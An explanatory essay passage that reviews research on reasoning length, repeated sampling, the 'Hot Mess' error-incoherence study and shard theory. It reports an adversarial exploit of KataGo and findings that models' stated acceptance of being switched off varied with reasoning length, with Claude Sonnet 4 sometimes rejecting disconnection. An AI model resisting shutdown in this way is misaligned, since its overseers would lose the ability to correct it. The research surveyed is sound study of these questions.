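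Jones was surprised that training and search substitute for each other so easily, since a search uses far less computation than a training run. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. The rate of ten to fifteen comes from one simple game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found strength growing with training computation in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, but that finding doesn't show how much search the training replaces.

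The exchange rate describes average strength and can hide positions that a program misjudges however long it searches. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The opponent lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo searched deeply enough to beat any human professional and still lost more than 97% of these games. Much deeper search reduced the losses but did not end them. This type of search relies on the network to evaluate the positions where it stops. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe in nearly all of them, searching more positions does not change the overall evaluation.

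### Averaging many attempts

A language model can also use extra computation by answering the same question many times. If the attempts are independent, the expected squared error of the average of $n$ answers is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The bias $b$ is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single answer. More attempts reduce only the error that comes from variance.

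Suppose that a model answers the disease question with 81% on average, and that its answers vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Another model averages 20% but is much more erratic, with a standard deviation of 30. The right answer is 17%. The typical errors, in percentage points, are:

| Attempts averaged | Steady model, centred on 81% | Erratic model, centred on 20% |
|---|---|---|
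| 1 | 64.8 | 30.1 |
| 25 | 64.0 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited | 64 | 3 |

For the steady model, the average converges on 81%, not 17%. Making 25 attempts takes 25 times the computation for less than one point of improvement. This fits the earlier betting tests, in which averaging five runs barely improved the coherence of GPT-OSS-120B.

Voting works the same way when the answers are not numbers. If a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time, a majority vote over 25 attempts is right about 85% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, the vote is right only about 15% of the time.

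Voting improves accuracy modestly. On two of the test sets in *Finding the Cracks* (2026), it raised a model's accuracy from 77.4% to 80.6% and from 28.0% to 31.8%. The paper's own method reached 88.2% and 49.7%. It looks for the critical words in a chain of thought, tries alternatives to them, and favors answers that stay the same when the question is paraphrased.

Varying the wording can remove errors that repetition does not, because part of the bias may be specific to one phrasing. In the disease example, one opening produced 81% and another 4%. Their average is about 43%, which is closer to the correct 17% than the first answer but further from it than the second. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 31%. Neither average is right, because the errors from two sets of bad weights need not cancel. But the disagreement between the two answers shows that something is wrong, which repeating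 the first question would not.

Combining different models has a similar limit if they share their mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) studied everyday causal problems in which changing a single word changes the right answer. Even errors that looked specific to one model also appeared in others, and people made similar ones. When people saw a problem twice, their accuracy on the first and second attempts was correlated (r = 0.60), so guessing and inattention can't fully explain the human errors.

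Agreement between attempts can even increase as accuracy falls. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on questions from a graduate economics exam, with and without a misleading extra passage. The passage made 37 of them less accurate, and models that reasoned before answering lost as much accuracy as the others. Over five rounds, models without a reasoning mode gave the same final answer slightly more often when the passage was included, because they settled on the wrong one. Models that reasoned by default did so slightly less often. Both changes were only one or two hundredths on the paper's consistency score.

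### Steps that come from the same mapping

A chain of thought does more than average, because later steps can use earlier ones. For a question $x$, a chain $s$ and a final answer $a$, the probability of the answer is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_s P(a \mid x, s)\,P(s \mid x)$$

The same network chooses which reasoning steps to write and reads them when it produces the answer. A habit learned in training can therefore affect the choice of steps, the steps themselves, or the conclusion.

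Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found all three kinds of influence when GPT-4 decoded seven-letter strings in shift ciphers. Without written steps, GPT-4 got almost none right at most shifts. When it wrote out the decoding letter by letter, it got 32% right on average. Its accuracy with steps was 26% when the answers were nonsense such as "xcbrouw" and 70% when they were common words such as "mariner". It also did unusually well at the common shift of 13, although that shift takes the most counting.

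Decoding is a good test here because each step produces one letter, and the final answer should be those letters joined together. At a shift of 4, GPT-4 got every letter right for 21 of 100 nonsense strings but gave a wrong final answer for 14 of those 21. With common words, it made a mistake in the letters for 74 of 100 but still gave the right word in 34 of those cases. If the letters spell "STAZ", a model strongly biased toward "STAY" will write "STAY", which corrects the answer if the Z was a mistake but introduces an error if the Z was right.

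The written letters still mattered. When the researchers told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell back to about the level without steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes how a model can respond when researchers plant an error in its chain of reasoning. In one problem, someone has five apples and buys three more, but the altered step says she buys seven, for a total of 12. The model may continue with 12, correct the mistake and answer 8, or answer 8 without mentioning the mistake. In the last case, the answer does not depend on the written reasoning.

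Small errors also add up over a long chain, as they did over the generated coin flips, unless the model corrects them. With a 2% chance of an error at each of 50 steps, a chain has no errors only 36% of the time. If the model corrects nine errors in ten, the chain ends up fully correct about 90% of the time.

### When extra steps escape the mapping

A chain of thought helps most when it replaces an unfamiliar problem with familiar ones. For the disease question, a model can write that the odds are 1 to 99 before the test, multiply by 20 to get 20 to 99, and divide 20 by 119 to get 17%. Each step is arithmetic that is common in the model's training data. The result is the same whichever way the question opens, so the contradiction between 81% and 4% disappears.

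Prabhakar and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4's accuracy was nearly perfect when they gave it the cipher problem as sequences of numbers to add and subtract. The model could do the necessary calculation, but other habits affected its answers when it worked with letters.

Checking an answer can help even when the model can't find a better procedure. Suppose a model's answers are right 60% of the time, and a check passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. About 88% of the answers that pass are then right. But if the check relies on the same misunderstanding that produced the wrong answers and passes 95% of them too, only 60% of the answers that pass are right, which is no better than without the check. A model rereading its own work is often closer to the second case than a proof checker or a set of software tests is.

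*A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) found only limited improvement when an older model wrote several answers and kept the best, or criticized and revised its own answer. It attributes this partly to the reward model that scored the answers and partly to the older model's ability to follow long instructions. The reasoning model o1 did better on most tasks.

Tools let a model do part of the work without relying on its learned mapping. A short Python program decodes "xcbrouw" as reliably as "mariner" because it doesn't use word probabilities. McCoy and colleagues suggested adding such components to reasoning models for this reason. But the model still has to write the right program. If it chooses the wrong quantity to compute, as DeepSeek V4-Pro did in the battery problem, accurate arithmetic won't correct the mistake.

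Some questions can't be answered by computing or checking anything. A model asked for the chance that a war will end this year can make its answer consistent with its other answers, but the forecast may be no better. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that on questions that mostly require knowing facts, longer reasoning stopped helping or made answers worse. This is expected, because a model can't work out an obscure person's date of birth if its weights don't contain it.

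### What reasoning models gained

Reasoning models are trained to produce long chains of thought, so they should use the methods above more often and more skilfully. They do make some errors of habit much less often. McCoy and colleagues tested o1-preview on common tasks and on rare variants of the same difficulty, such as forming an acronym from the first letter of each word and from the second. Unlike earlier models, o1-preview did about equally well on both versions of every task. On acronyms, it scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one.

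Nearly perfect scores can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list substantially better in alphabetical than in reverse alphabetical order. It decoded ciphers with a shift of 13 more accurately than those with a shift of 12 when the hidden text was improbable, but not when it was highly probable. The gap in its performance between probable and improbable messages also remained.

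OpenAI reports how many tokens (words or pieces of words) o1-preview uses in its hidden reasoning. In two of the five pairs, the model used far more of them on the rare version, although its accuracy was almost the same on both versions. In the other three pairs, the counts were nearly identical. Where the counts differed, the extra reasoning had compensated for the weaker guess, much as the vision network described earlier needed more rounds of correction for unfamiliar digits.

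McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining effects. Generating text may favour common strings at every step, or the model may score a chain of thought as more plausible when it leads to a common answer. They could not test either explanation because OpenAI hid the chains of thought. The model dates from 2024, and in current models the effect may appear only on still harder tasks, or not at all.

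### Where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More reasoning can also make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to show this. In the simplest, the model reads a statement like "You have an apple and an orange", along with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and has to say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. In one set-up, the researchers asked the model for more or less reasoning. In the other, they let it decide how much to do, collected five answers to each question, and ranked them by length.

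Claude Opus 4 answered almost every counting question correctly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. In its reasoning, it reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much steadier. DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped the most, from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only when the model chose its own reasoning length. In that set-up, an attempt may be long because the model has already made a mistake, so the drop is weak evidence that length caused the errors. Claude's accuracy fell whether or not the model chose its own reasoning length, which is better evidence.

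Familiar wording made models apply memorized solutions. One question resembles the birthday paradox, a puzzle about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asks only how many rooms there are. Claude Opus 4 and R1 recognized the puzzle, said so, and began a complicated calculation. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognize. In these cases, the models used the extra computation to apply a cached heuristic instead of correcting it.

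Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours correlated with actual grades at 0.73. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours, but with more reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which are much weaker predictors. Including a few examples of real students and their grades in the prompt largely prevented this. Examples give the model something to check its guesses against, and without them longer reasoning only added more plausible-sounding reasons.

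Longer reasoning did not always hurt accuracy. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high, and many combinations of model and task showed no trend. o3 improved with more reasoning when the distractors were Python code and it followed a set reasoning budget. Gema and colleagues were looking for failures, so their results show that longer reasoning can hurt but not how often it does in ordinary use. The models they tested are also more than a year old.

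One of their results concerns whether a model says it would object to being switched off, for example because its developers had built a better assistant. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that raised no objection fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for R1 it hardly changed. The questions were worded the same throughout, so Sonnet 4's stated preference depended partly on how much it wrote before answering. It was the only model with a clear trend of this kind, and its reasoning often included doubts about whether the preference was real.

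### Consistency with and without reasoning

Several 2026 studies tested newer models with reasoning mode on and off. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense questions, reasoning raised overall accuracy by 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it in several categories. The paper also reports a consistency score, which falls below a model's accuracy when some of its right answers are not repeatable. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest consistency, at 74.0%, but its accuracy was 80.3%, so it did not always repeat its correct answers.

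*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested whether five model families give consistent moral verdicts when the wording or the people's demographic details change, with and without reasoning. Ten questions each came in two wordings, and every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine in both modes. Two models dropped from ten matches to nine when they reasoned. Another ten scenarios each came in three versions that differed only in demographic details. DeepSeek-V3.1 contradicted itself on three of these without reasoning and one with it, and GPT-5.5 went from two to one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at one. This is the most direct comparison of the two modes, and it leans towards reasoning reducing inconsistency, but a change of one or two scenarios could easily be chance.

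Turning reasoning on can also change a model's answer to the same question. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) studied the words "some" and "or". Someone who hears "Some of the students passed" usually concludes that not all of them did, although the sentence is literally true if everyone passed. Turning reasoning on moved answers towards the literal reading by 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 17 points for both Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the question offered three possible answers, the everyday reading was rare for every model (0% to 9%). Neither reading is a mistake, so no check could determine which one the model should prefer.

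## Whether longer reasoning makes failures more random

A model that gets a question wrong may give the same wrong answer on every attempt, or a different answer each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of language models' error comes from variation between attempts, and whether that share changes as the models reason longer or as developers make them larger. The work was done through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and its premise comes from an essay that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, published three years earlier.

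### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory. He was responding to a common argument that a superintelligent AI with a slightly wrong goal would be disastrous. In the standard example, a paperclip company tells a machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and the machine overthrows governments to do it. He pointed out that this argument assumes a smarter machine will also be "supercoherent", pursuing one goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. Against this assumption, he noted that people are the smartest animals yet hold conflicting goals and sabotage their own plans, and that when language models misbehave, small changes in the prompt or the random seed often change what they do.

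He tested it by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five then ranked every entity by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One person both wrote a list and did a ranking, but nobody ranked both qualities or knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and models alike, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

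Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment. The raters agreed well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood "coherence" differently. He also suggested that smarter creatures might only look less coherent because people understand fewer of their actions. His question to the raters combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed goal explains the entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermines itself. These two are different, since a large company can pursue dozens of goals without undermining any of them. The survey is therefore evidence about what a few scientists associate with the word "coherent", and only weak evidence about how machines behave.

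A footnote in the essay restates the theory in measurable terms. A system whose errors come mostly from bias reliably does something other than what people want, while one whose errors come mostly from variance does different things on different occasions.

### Error-incoherence on a four-option question

For a multiple-choice question, let $y$ be a list with 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and let $f$ be the list of probabilities that the model gives on one attempt. A model that simply picks an option gives it a probability of 1. With $\bar f$ for the average of $f$ over many attempts, the squared error splits into two parts:

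$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - f\|^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\|y - \bar f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar f - f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Error-incoherence is the variance's share of the total over a set of questions:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and near 1 if the average answer is close to right and nearly all the error is variation between attempts.

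Suppose that the right answer is A and that four models each try the question 30 times:

| Answers in 30 attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 27 times, B 3 times | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| A 12 times, B, C and D 6 times each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| A 12 times, B 18 times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| B 30 times | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

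For the model that spreads its answers over all four options, the average is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the others. The squared bias is $0.6^2 + 3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.48$, and the variance is the remaining 0.72 of the 1.20. The model that prefers B has the same accuracy, but its error-incoherence is lower because it usually makes the same mistake.

The table also shows that the most accurate of the four models has the highest error-incoherence, so a high score is not a sign of a bad model. Guessing at random among four options would score only 0.5. When a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same option, its error-incoherence on that question equals the proportion of attempts it gets right.

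For their main results on multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues use a version of this split with the Kullback-Leibler divergence in place of squared distances, and they report the same patterns with either measure. Textbooks usually apply the split to models that differ in their training, but these researchers keep the model fixed and vary the random choice of words and, for some tests, the worked examples in the prompt.

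### What they tested

The commercial models were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI. To study size, the researchers used the Qwen3 family with reasoning turned on. They gave these models four kinds of task:

- GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.
- MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.
- SWE-bench, in which a model working as a software agent fixes real problems reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. Automated tests check the result, and the error is the share of tests that the code fails.
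- Safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being switched off, for which the researchers had labelled the desired answers.

They collected at least 30 attempts per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples, with three attempts per set. In a check with 100 attempts per question, the overall estimates settled after around 30 attempts, though estimates for individual questions may not. They also let the commercial models give a probability for each option, so that uncertainty could appear in the probabilities instead of leading to a random pick.

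### Longer attempts

When the researchers sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on all four kinds of task. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same error-incoherence on questions they reasoned about for a similar length, although the larger models answered more accurately. The researchers also removed the answer options from the safety questions and found that the models' free-text replies generally varied more when the reasoning was longer. In one example, chosen for its high variability, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between accepting and rejecting disconnection on almost every attempt.

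Models reason for longer on harder questions, so this comparison mixes length with difficulty. To separate them, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those shorter and longer than that question's median. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence on both GPQA and SWE-bench, but about the same accuracy.

This comparison holds the question constant, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the scatter. For some questions, a short argument may be able to make only one answer plausible, while a long argument can make several plausible. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question itself, whatever model was answering it. An attempt may also run long because the model was already unsure.

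Asking a model to reason for longer tests more directly whether length itself affects error-incoherence, and it gave a different result. Larger reasoning budgets, which developers set when they send a question, raised accuracy on GPQA. They also slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and naturally long attempts. The companies don't disclose how these budgets work, but Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chance to notice and correct its mistakes. To look for evidence of this, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU a higher count went with higher error-incoherence.

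The longer attempts were more random, but lengthening attempts did not make them more random. Unusual length is perhaps better treated as a warning sign of randomness than as its cause.

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance fell in proportion to $1/E$, where $E$ is the number of answers in a group, and the bias stayed the same. In the table's second row, averaging groups of eight would cut the variance from 0.72 to 0.09 and error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.16, but no amount of averaging would bring the error below 0.48. The researchers note that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, since it usually can't undo an action and try again.

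### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, the researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and rose, though noisily, on the hardest. Squared bias fell at about the same rate in all groups, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. The Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families gave broadly similar results, except that error-incoherence did not rise with size for Llama 3 on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

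Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of the fall on easy questions. Hägele and colleagues assume that the keys contain none. If a key has the wrong answer to a question, a model that always answers it correctly will look consistently wrong, which counts as bias. As models improve, such cases should make up more of their remaining error on easy questions and so lower the score.

### A network that imitates an optimizer

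In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a program that walks downhill in small steps. The landscape was a valley in four dimensions,

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^\top A\,(x-b)$$

where $b$ is the lowest point and the matrix $A$ makes the valley 50 times more curved in its steepest direction than in its shallowest. The transformers had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. They learned from 20,000 paths to predict each step as a string of digits. The researchers then started each network at 4,096 random points and let it take 2,048 steps by its own predictions. The distance of the average end point from $b$ gave the bias, and the spread of the end points gave the variance.

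Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over a long path.

However, "random" doesn't fit this result, because the networks always wrote the most probable digit. Two runs from the same starting point would follow exactly the same path, so all of the variance comes from the different starting points. Suppose a network always stops 0.1 short of the lowest point of a one-dimensional valley, which is at 0. It ends at −0.1 when it starts from the left and at 0.1 when it starts from the right. The average is 0, so the measure gives no bias and an error-incoherence of 1, although the network makes the same mistake every time.

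### Why failures might scatter more

Hägele and colleagues did not test a mechanism, but they offer two reasons to expect scatter. One is that small random errors accumulate over a long series of steps unless something corrects them. Accumulation alone would not raise error-incoherence, though. Suppose each step adds a random error with a variance of 1 and a constant drift of 0.1. After $n$ steps the variance is $n$ and the squared bias is $0.01n^2$, so the variance's share of the error is 91% after 10 steps, 50% after 100 and 20% after 400. A steady drift would therefore make long attempts fail more consistently, whereas the models failed less consistently. The comparison is loose because answers to a multiple-choice question can't drift without limit.

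Their other reason is that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step, and that almost no dynamical systems (a set of measure zero) behave as optimizers of a fixed goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post published soon after the study, quotes a reply from the model Claude Opus 4.5 that systems that write grammatical English also have measure zero, yet language models write it because training does not pick systems at random. One of the researchers answered that this was the point, since developers have to work hard for every useful property. If so, the argument gives no reason to think that consistent pursuit of a goal is harder to train than grammar.

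### Objections to the measure

The critic mainly objects that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise even when a model's bias and variance both fall. If the squared bias falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and the variance from 0.40 to 0.20, the total error drops from 0.80 to 0.30, but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%. The critic's own example is a model with a variance of a thousandth and a bias of a millionth, so nearly all of its very small error is variance. At the other extreme, a broken program that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of zero.

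A commenter added that varying one's behaviour is sometimes the best policy. A good player of rock-paper-scissors chooses at random, and a measure that compared the player's moves across games would attribute much of the difference between them to variance. This does not affect the study's multiple-choice questions, which have one right answer each, but it would matter if the measure were applied to negotiations or games.

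The results on size drew the sharpest dispute. The abstract emphasizes that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". The critic called this selective, because error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew in most of the size experiments, as it did for Gemma 3 on four of the five groups of MMLU questions. Another commenter pointed out that the critic had also overstated the size results, and the critic corrected the wording. The critic accepted that the study could fairly have reported that incoherence rises with task length.

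The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that rise, though some readers thought even that was trivial, since everyone makes more random slips on harder tasks. On a question with one tempting wrong answer, a model's error-incoherence falls from 0.9 to 0.4 when its accuracy falls from 90% to 40%. Hard questions can mislead a model consistently, so the researchers had to measure the direction of the trend.

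The measure also merges failures with different causes. A software agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, act without looking up a fact it needed, or have all the relevant information and weigh it badly. Any of these could make results vary between runs, but the remedies differ. Repeating the instruction just before the agent acts might help if the agent had lost track of it, but would not help if the agent had never looked up the fact.

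*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures by what happens within a single attempt. In a committed failure, the model locks onto a wrong line of reasoning early, and words after that point make the failure harder to detect. In the other kind, the model's uncertainty builds up throughout the attempt. The researchers' predictions held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and dataset. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, a committed failure is bias if the model commits to the same wrong path on the next attempt, and variance if it doesn't.

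### The reply and the new name

The researchers accepted part of the criticism. One of them wrote in the thread that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would describe the measure more precisely. The measure doesn't capture how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within one attempt fit together. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment.

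On model size, the researchers kept their position that greater capability does not reliably make errors more consistent. They argued that error-incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of their three settings, but those two are the survey and the toy optimizer. Results are mixed in the third, the only setting that tests real language models of different sizes. The researchers also pointed out that AI companies work to reduce total error without aiming for a particular balance of bias and variance.

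Hägele and colleagues then revised both *The Hot Mess of AI* and its blog post. The abstract on the website of the 2026 ICLR conference, where the paper appeared, says that the longer models reason, "the more incoherent they become". The revised abstract describes the models' failures this way instead. Much of the paper now uses "error-incoherence", though the abstract still uses "incoherence". In the blog post, they replaced the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" with one about errors, and described the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

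The revisions changed the wording more than the evidence. The researchers ran the experiments in the summer of 2025, and there seems to be no published replication on newer models. Current models may fail differently, especially on long tasks that the tested models could barely attempt. The revised post still infers that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a model pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, but measuring how scattered the failures are isn't enough to establish this.

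### Repeatable errors and amortization

Error-incoherence does not show whether a failure comes from a learned shortcut. The limited mapping in the invented disease example always answers 81% to one opening and 4% to the other, though the right answer is 17%. If researchers test only the first opening, the squared error of 0.41 is all bias, so error-incoherence is zero.

If the researchers use each opening for half of the attempts, the average answer is 42.5%. The squared bias is then 0.065 and the variance 0.148, so error-incoherence is 70%. The system's weights and its two answers are the same in both tests, so the results differ only because of what the researchers chose to vary.

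A learned mapping can also give varying answers when the wording of a question is fixed. Suppose a network faces a rare question and assigns 30% probability to the right option, 40% to one wrong option and 15% to each of the other two. If the software picks options at random in these proportions, error-incoherence is about 50%. At temperature zero, the software always picks the same wrong option, so error-incoherence is zero. The level of error-incoherence therefore doesn't show whether the network has an amortization gap.

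For amortization, it would be more useful to split the error three ways. With $c$ for the prompt's context, such as its wording or worked examples, and $\bar f_c$ for the average answer in that context,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c\,\|\bar f_c - \bar f\|^2}_{\text{differences between contexts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|f - \bar f_c\|^2 \mid c\big]}_{\text{differences between attempts}}$$

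A limited mapping that responds to superficial features of a prompt would add to the bias and to the differences between contexts, and repeating the same prompt reduces neither. For GPQA, the researchers compared how often answers changed with a new random seed and with new worked examples. But their error-incoherence figures combine both kinds of change into a single variance, so we can't tell from them how much of the scatter would remain if every prompt stayed the same.

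## Context-bound behaviour and the stable pursuit of goals

An agent's mistakes can vary even when its goal stays the same. A courier who takes a different wrong turning each day is still trying to reach the same house. Error-incoherence measures how much the mistakes vary, so it doesn't show whether a system has a stable goal.

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to plan the cheapest possible holiday. The agent's goal is stable within the task if it is still looking for low prices at the two-hundredth step, after reading dozens of advertisements for better hotels. The goal is stable across wordings if the agent plans the same sort of trip when the person instead writes "I want to spend as little as I can". A broader aim, such as saving this person money, is stable across tasks if it also shapes how the agent orders groceries.

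An agent can have one kind of stability without the others. AlphaZero plays to win from the first move to the last, but it has no aims outside its board games. A language model that is sensitive to wording might consistently pursue one aim after one version of a request, and a different aim just as consistently after another version.

### Learned trade-offs

The argument that amortized systems lack stable goals starts from the fact that they respond to a new situation as they learned to respond to similar ones. Situations that look different can therefore trigger different learned rules, which weigh competing considerations differently. If so, no single goal explains all of a system's choices.

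For example, suppose an agent learned about shopping from bargain hunters and about travel from business people. It has its user spend an extra hour collecting a parcel to save $12, but pays an extra $40 for a flight that saves the user an hour. Together the two choices cost the user $28 and save no time. The first makes sense only if an hour is worth less than $12 to the user, and the second only if it is worth more than $40.

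With enough added detail, a single goal can fit any behaviour. Someone could rescue the goal here, for example, by pointing out that an hour in an airport may be more unpleasant than an hour at a parcel depot. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate the problem with a bottle cap. If a goal scores 1 when the cap does exactly what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, the cap pursues that goal perfectly. So a goal explains a system only if it is much simpler than a list of the system's actions and predicts unseen choices. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models passed a limited test of this kind by predicting choices left out of the fitting.

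### What selection produces

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximizing fitness (roughly, success in passing on genes). *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains the idea with taste buds. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most valuable food. The same liking now leads them to ice cream, although too many calories harm them. Someone deliberately trying to maximize their genetic fitness would never eat a cookie unless they were starving.

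Tooby and Cosmides give the reason in a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*. Natural selection can't tailor behaviour to an individual's specific situation. It favours whatever worked well on average in the situations that ancestors met. Those situations correspond to the query distribution, which didn't include ice cream.

Taste buds are evidence that people do not pursue the quantity that evolution selected for, but they do not show whether people pursue something else. Yudkowsky also describes a person who wants chocolate, plans how to get more and eats it, and that person can be very persistent.

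Alex Turner makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He thinks very capable agents mostly won't become reward optimizers, though many people expected them to.

Turner bases this claim on how reward changes a network. For example, a person might press a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the rules in the robot's network that led to the rubbish reaching the bin, which might include "if something that looks like rubbish is near the centre of view, grab it". None of these rules has to refer to the reward. Training for high reward also favours anything that always accompanies the reward, such as a tidy floor. Turner adds that evolution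 selected for fitness without producing creatures that care mainly about fitness, so selecting for a quantity can't by itself guarantee a system that pursues it.

Turner expects that if the robot understood the button, it would leave it alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and the rubbish would then stay on the floor. This reasoning assumes that the robot already cares about future rubbish, and in more than one situation. His essay therefore argues against the agent having one particular goal, but partly relies on it having another.

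In a 2023 note, Turner limited the essay to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly from reward, without planning. He also discusses an exception, value iteration, which spreads the value of a reward back through every situation that could lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent trained that way would travel there to take it. Turner has since dropped one of his arguments, that agents learn about reward too late for it to become their main goal, because language models have already read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins.

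Turner and Quintin Pope developed the constructive side of this view as shard theory in 2022. A shard is a part of a system's decision-making that past rewards have strengthened in certain contexts and becomes active in similar ones. A person might have one shard that responds to friends, another to sweets and another to embarrassment. Behaviour depends on which shards are active and how strongly each favours an option, so people can act differently at a party and at work without their values changing. On this view, uncertainty about one's own values is normal for people and should be expected in AI systems trained by reinforcement learning.

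A cleaning robot might have two shards. One adds 3 points to any move towards visible rubbish, and the other subtracts 5 points from any move that passes close to visible glass. The robot walks straight to a can in an empty corridor, but keeps away if a glass vase stands in the way. If a curtain hides the vase, the robot walks through the curtain and breaks the vase. A robot that planned for a clean room and an unbroken vase would take a detour if it had seen the vase a minute earlier. The shard-driven robot would do so only if its memory of the vase also activated the second shard.

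According to shard theory, trade-offs should shift with the cues present. Language models' sensitivity to wording fits this prediction but is weak evidence for shards, because a system with one goal could also misread some wordings of that goal.

### The digger wasp

The best-known example of an animal apparently acting on resemblance alone is the female *Sphex* wasp. She paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and then pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version of the story, the wasp did this forty times and never pulled the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routines, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett returned to the story repeatedly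 over 30 years.

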